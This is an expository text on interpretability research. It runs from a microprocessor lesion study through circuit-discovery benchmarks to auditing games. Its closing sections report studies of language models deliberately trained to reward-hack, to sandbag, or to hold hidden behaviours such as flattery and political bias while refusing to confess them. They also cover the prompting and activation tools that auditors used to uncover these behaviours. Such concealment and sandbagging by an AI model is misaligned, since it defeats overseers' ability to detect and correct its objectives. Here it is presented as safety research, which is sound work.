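In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a similar check on a real device, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and Atari's early games console used a nearly identical one. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or tiny switches, connect. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate every wire and transistor while the chip started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

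Engineers know how this chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the unit that adds two stored numbers. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead anyone to that description.

They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of the three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others kept all three games from starting. Removing any of the remaining 385 kept only one or two games from starting. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of these transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong*.

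It doesn't, because each transistor helps with some simple operation that any program may use. Suppose a transistor carries a 1 from the eights column to the sixteens column when the chip adds binary numbers. The chip needs that transistor to add 9 + 8 but not 3 + 4. If only *Donkey Kong* happens to do a sum like 9 + 8 while starting up, removing the transistor will stop only *Donkey Kong*. The researcher's theory would then wrongly predict that a fourth game with such a sum would start without the transistor.

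Damage to larger parts can be easier to interpret. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an earlier parable, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer. The ones that can't display video properly all have damage to the video card, so she correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video. But she can't explain how it produces a picture. Jonas and Kording likewise regard locating a function as only the first step towards understanding.

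Methods that only observe activity had similar trouble. Five transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though none of them directly set it. Another method tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in a second. It correctly detected that the chip's registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. In *Pitfall*, however, it failed to detect the accumulator's effect on the registers.

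The study mainly assesses the mechanism test as neuroscientists often apply it. It also supports the earlier point about copies, because Jonas and Kording's simulation reproduced the chip's activity in full, but they got their understanding of the chip from computer engineering.

### Is the chip a fair comparison?

Jonas and Kording list many differences between a processor and a brain. Neurons have far more inputs than transistors, work more slowly and in parallel, and are partly random. Evolution produced the brain, while a small team designed the chip in a few years. They argue that several of these differences should make the chip easier to study, because it has one type of transistor, it behaves the same way every time, and an experimenter can change any part of it.

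The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. Starting a video game uses many of the chip's abilities at once, so a failure could have many causes. Jonas and Kording accept that they might have learned more from the lesions if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They couldn't write such a program for a brain, but researchers can come much closer with a neural network. Nanda and colleagues, for example, trained one only to add.

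The lesion experiment also recorded only whether each game started, so it missed the kind of evidence found in the particular mistakes a damaged adding network makes. Jonas and Kording say the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone could think of it. Their results count against the hope that a description will emerge from enough data, but not against using interventions to test a description someone already has.

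### Programs compiled into transformers

Neural networks with known algorithms allow a closer comparison. David Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, which turns a short, human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, with no training. Their paper, *Tracr* (2023), likens interpretability research without such networks to inventing a microscope lens without pointing it at a familiar shape.

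Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network to recover the original program from a Tracr transformer's weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs did the same job as the originals. A large share of its programs would therefore pass the predictive test despite differing from the original code, although some of the differences may be trivial, such as two steps in a different order.

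A method's success on Tracr networks is weak evidence that it will work on ordinary ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero, and that no two of its concepts share units. A method that relies on these properties may fail on a trained network.

### Planting a circuit by training

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained networks to follow known programs. InterpBench contains 86 of these networks, including one that names the recipient in sentences like those about Mary and John.

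1. The researchers assign each step of the program to a part of the new network.
2. They swap the activation for one step in both the program and the network, and train the network to give the same answer as the program.
3. They swap activations in parts of the network that have no assigned step, and train the network to keep its answer the same.

Without the third step, the unassigned parts also affected the output. With it, the 16 main networks passed both kinds of swap on every input in a validation set, and their weights looked much more like those of ordinary networks.

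Gupta and colleagues used the benchmark to compare five circuit-search methods for the mechanism test, scoring each by how well it separated the planted connections from the rest. ACDC, which removes connections and checks the effect on the output, was among the best. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen score for an older method, subnetwork probing, about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, using circuits people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two. EAP-IG, which estimates each connection's effect from the slope of the network's error, did about as well as ACDC with less direct intervention.

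In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted the connections that differed between the planted circuit and the one each method found. Across 17 InterpBench networks, EAP-IG averaged 2.98 errors per network and the simpler EAP averaged 3.61. About three-quarters of the errors were missing connections. These averages are not success rates, because three errors matter more in a small circuit than in a large one.

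Yin and colleagues' own method averaged 3.16 errors, although it only observes activations, without intervening on them. It uses the order of the layers to decide which part influences which. On these networks, correlations were nearly as informative as interventions, but Joshi and colleagues' ladder gives no reason to expect this in general.

The ranking also depends on what researchers are looking for. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) tested methods on five models. Methods that estimate or learn the importance of connections were best at finding circuits. A supervised method that learns which direction to swap was best at locating a variable from an algorithm. Sparse autoencoder components were no better than single units.

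### A score that prefers the worse circuit

Researchers who don't know a model's true circuit usually choose the candidate that best preserves the model's outputs when they replace the rest of the model. A candidate's score depends on what they use as the replacement.

The unit discussed earlier always outputs 10, and the next layer subtracts that 10. Circuit A contains three parts that carry useful information, while circuit B contains two of those parts and the constant unit. If everything outside the circuit is set to zero, A loses the 10 but the next layer still subtracts it, which may ruin A's answers and give B the higher score. If everything outside the circuit is set to its average activation instead, A should score higher.

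Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often such mistakes happen. They ran four discovery methods on ten InterpBench networks and on four tasks in ordinary pretrained models, then compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They called a circuit better if it gave the right answer more often on new inputs. On nearly every task, the right answer was defined as the full model's answer. For this check, they always replaced activations outside the circuit with activations from other inputs. The table shows the share of pairs in which the worse circuit did better on the usual score.

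| What replaces the rest of the network | InterpBench | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from another input | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Average activations | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zero | 28.9% | 41.2% |

When the replacements came from other inputs, the mistakes were usually small, lowering accuracy by two percentage points or less on average. They could be much larger when the researchers altered known circuits to make their own candidates. On one InterpBench task with zero replacement, the worse circuit got the better score in 71.7% of comparisons between the planted circuit and an altered one. The circuit with the better score agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often than the other.

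Geng and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the unnatural inputs that a circuit receives when the rest of the network is replaced. They took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals. For 96 of the pairs, they found a set of signals that, when restored, corrected the ranking and still did so on new inputs. They tried up to 50 sets for each pair, so the strength of this evidence depends on how often the same search would turn a correct ranking into a wrong one.

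In this study, a circuit that agrees with the model more often may be no closer to the planted one. On all ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the model at least as often, on average, as the planted circuit did. On one task, it found 30 different circuits of the planted circuit's size that all agreed with the model on every test input. At most one of them can be the planted circuit. Many may differ only in connections that hardly matter, but agreement with the model's answers is not enough to identify the planted circuit among them.

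### From planted circuits to ordinary ones

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their small, single-purpose networks will not work on leading language models. Lazebnik reasoned the same way from a radio, and Jonas and Kording from a chip. The presumption is reasonable, but a method can also fail because of how a program was planted in the network. The InterpBench networks match their programs so closely that the slopes used by EAP and subnetwork probing are very small. Gupta and colleagues suspect this is why those methods did badly, so the methods might do better on ordinary networks.

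There are stronger reasons to doubt that a test that succeeds on planted circuits will also succeed on ordinary models. When researchers removed the attention heads that copy a name in GPT-2 small, other heads took over. InterpBench's training discourages such backups, because a swap in the planted circuit has to change the answer just as it would in the program. Geng and colleagues also found more wrong rankings in ordinary models than in planted ones, although the tasks were different.

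Planting a known program in a network is unreliable. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 networks to the benchmark. In 21 cases the trained network failed to reproduce its program's behaviour, and another program took too long to compile, which left eight. The networks that remain may be those whose programs are easiest to learn, and perhaps easiest to find.

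Even when a circuit has been planted successfully, it is less certain how the network works than it is for a compiled program. Gupta and colleagues judge whether a network follows its circuit by testing it with swaps, which many discovery methods also rely on. When the team set units to zero instead, some parts outside the planted circuits affected the output. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider this kind of ablation unreliable.

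### Teams that searched for a hidden objective

Researchers can also plant an aim or a habit rather than an algorithm. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers), and then trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams examined the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

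Some of the techniques in that study take a model out of its usual role as an assistant. An auditor can have it write the user's next message or continue a plain document. The model may then reveal information that it has learned to withhold as an assistant.

An auditing game is mainly an engineering test, because a team wins by finding the objective and doesn't have to trace how the model pursues it. Three wins out of four are encouraging, but they involve only one objective in one model. The same people can't play again once they know the answer. Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. In a separate game that year, Jordan Taylor and colleagues planted sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests. Auditors who couldn't look inside the models failed to identify which ones were sandbagging.

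### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger version of the game. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available Meta model, each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned from sample conversations and half from invented documents that described the behaviour. The researchers then trained all of the models, some more strongly than others, not to confess to the behaviour.

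The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right, which made common habits such as flattery easier to guess.

| What the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
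| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the model's reply begins, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The baseline is conversation alone. None of the three best tools looks inside the model, and without the second model's help, these tools did no better than the baseline. Tools that use activations helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When the training against confession was stronger, the tools that use activations lowered the average success rate by between three and four percentage points.

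A tool can find real evidence without helping the auditor. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder picked out components for the input and output formats of programming problems. But the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same difficulty with evidence from conversations. A low score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence against a theory of what the components represent.

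The auditor did better with one of the models that express scepticism about AI regulation. It found this behaviour in one of 16 attempts using conversation alone, and in eight using the sparse autoencoder. Two of the tools that don't look inside the model brought the figure to 15. Someone who compared the autoencoder only with conversation would have greatly overestimated its value.

The best result in the table probably depends partly on how the models were trained. Having a model continue plain text worked especially well on models trained on documents, perhaps because it led them to repeat those documents. A model that acquired a bad habit by accident would not have been trained on documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues add that this kind of narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, whereas an accidental habit may be spread more widely.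 They advise researchers to test each tool on models trained in several ways.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) extends the audits to 163 models with planted biases about race, gender or age in clinical tasks. An auditing agent found racial biases most often and age biases least often. When it had no access to the model's internals, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model put its bias into words, so such an audit gives little assurance about a model that never mentions its bias. Among the models with a gender bias, those that had kept more of their original conversational quality revealed less to one tool that reads activations. An ordinary model has lost none of that quality, so its biases may be even harder to find. But among the models with a racial bias, the more accurate ones revealed more, so realism doesn't always make an audit harder.
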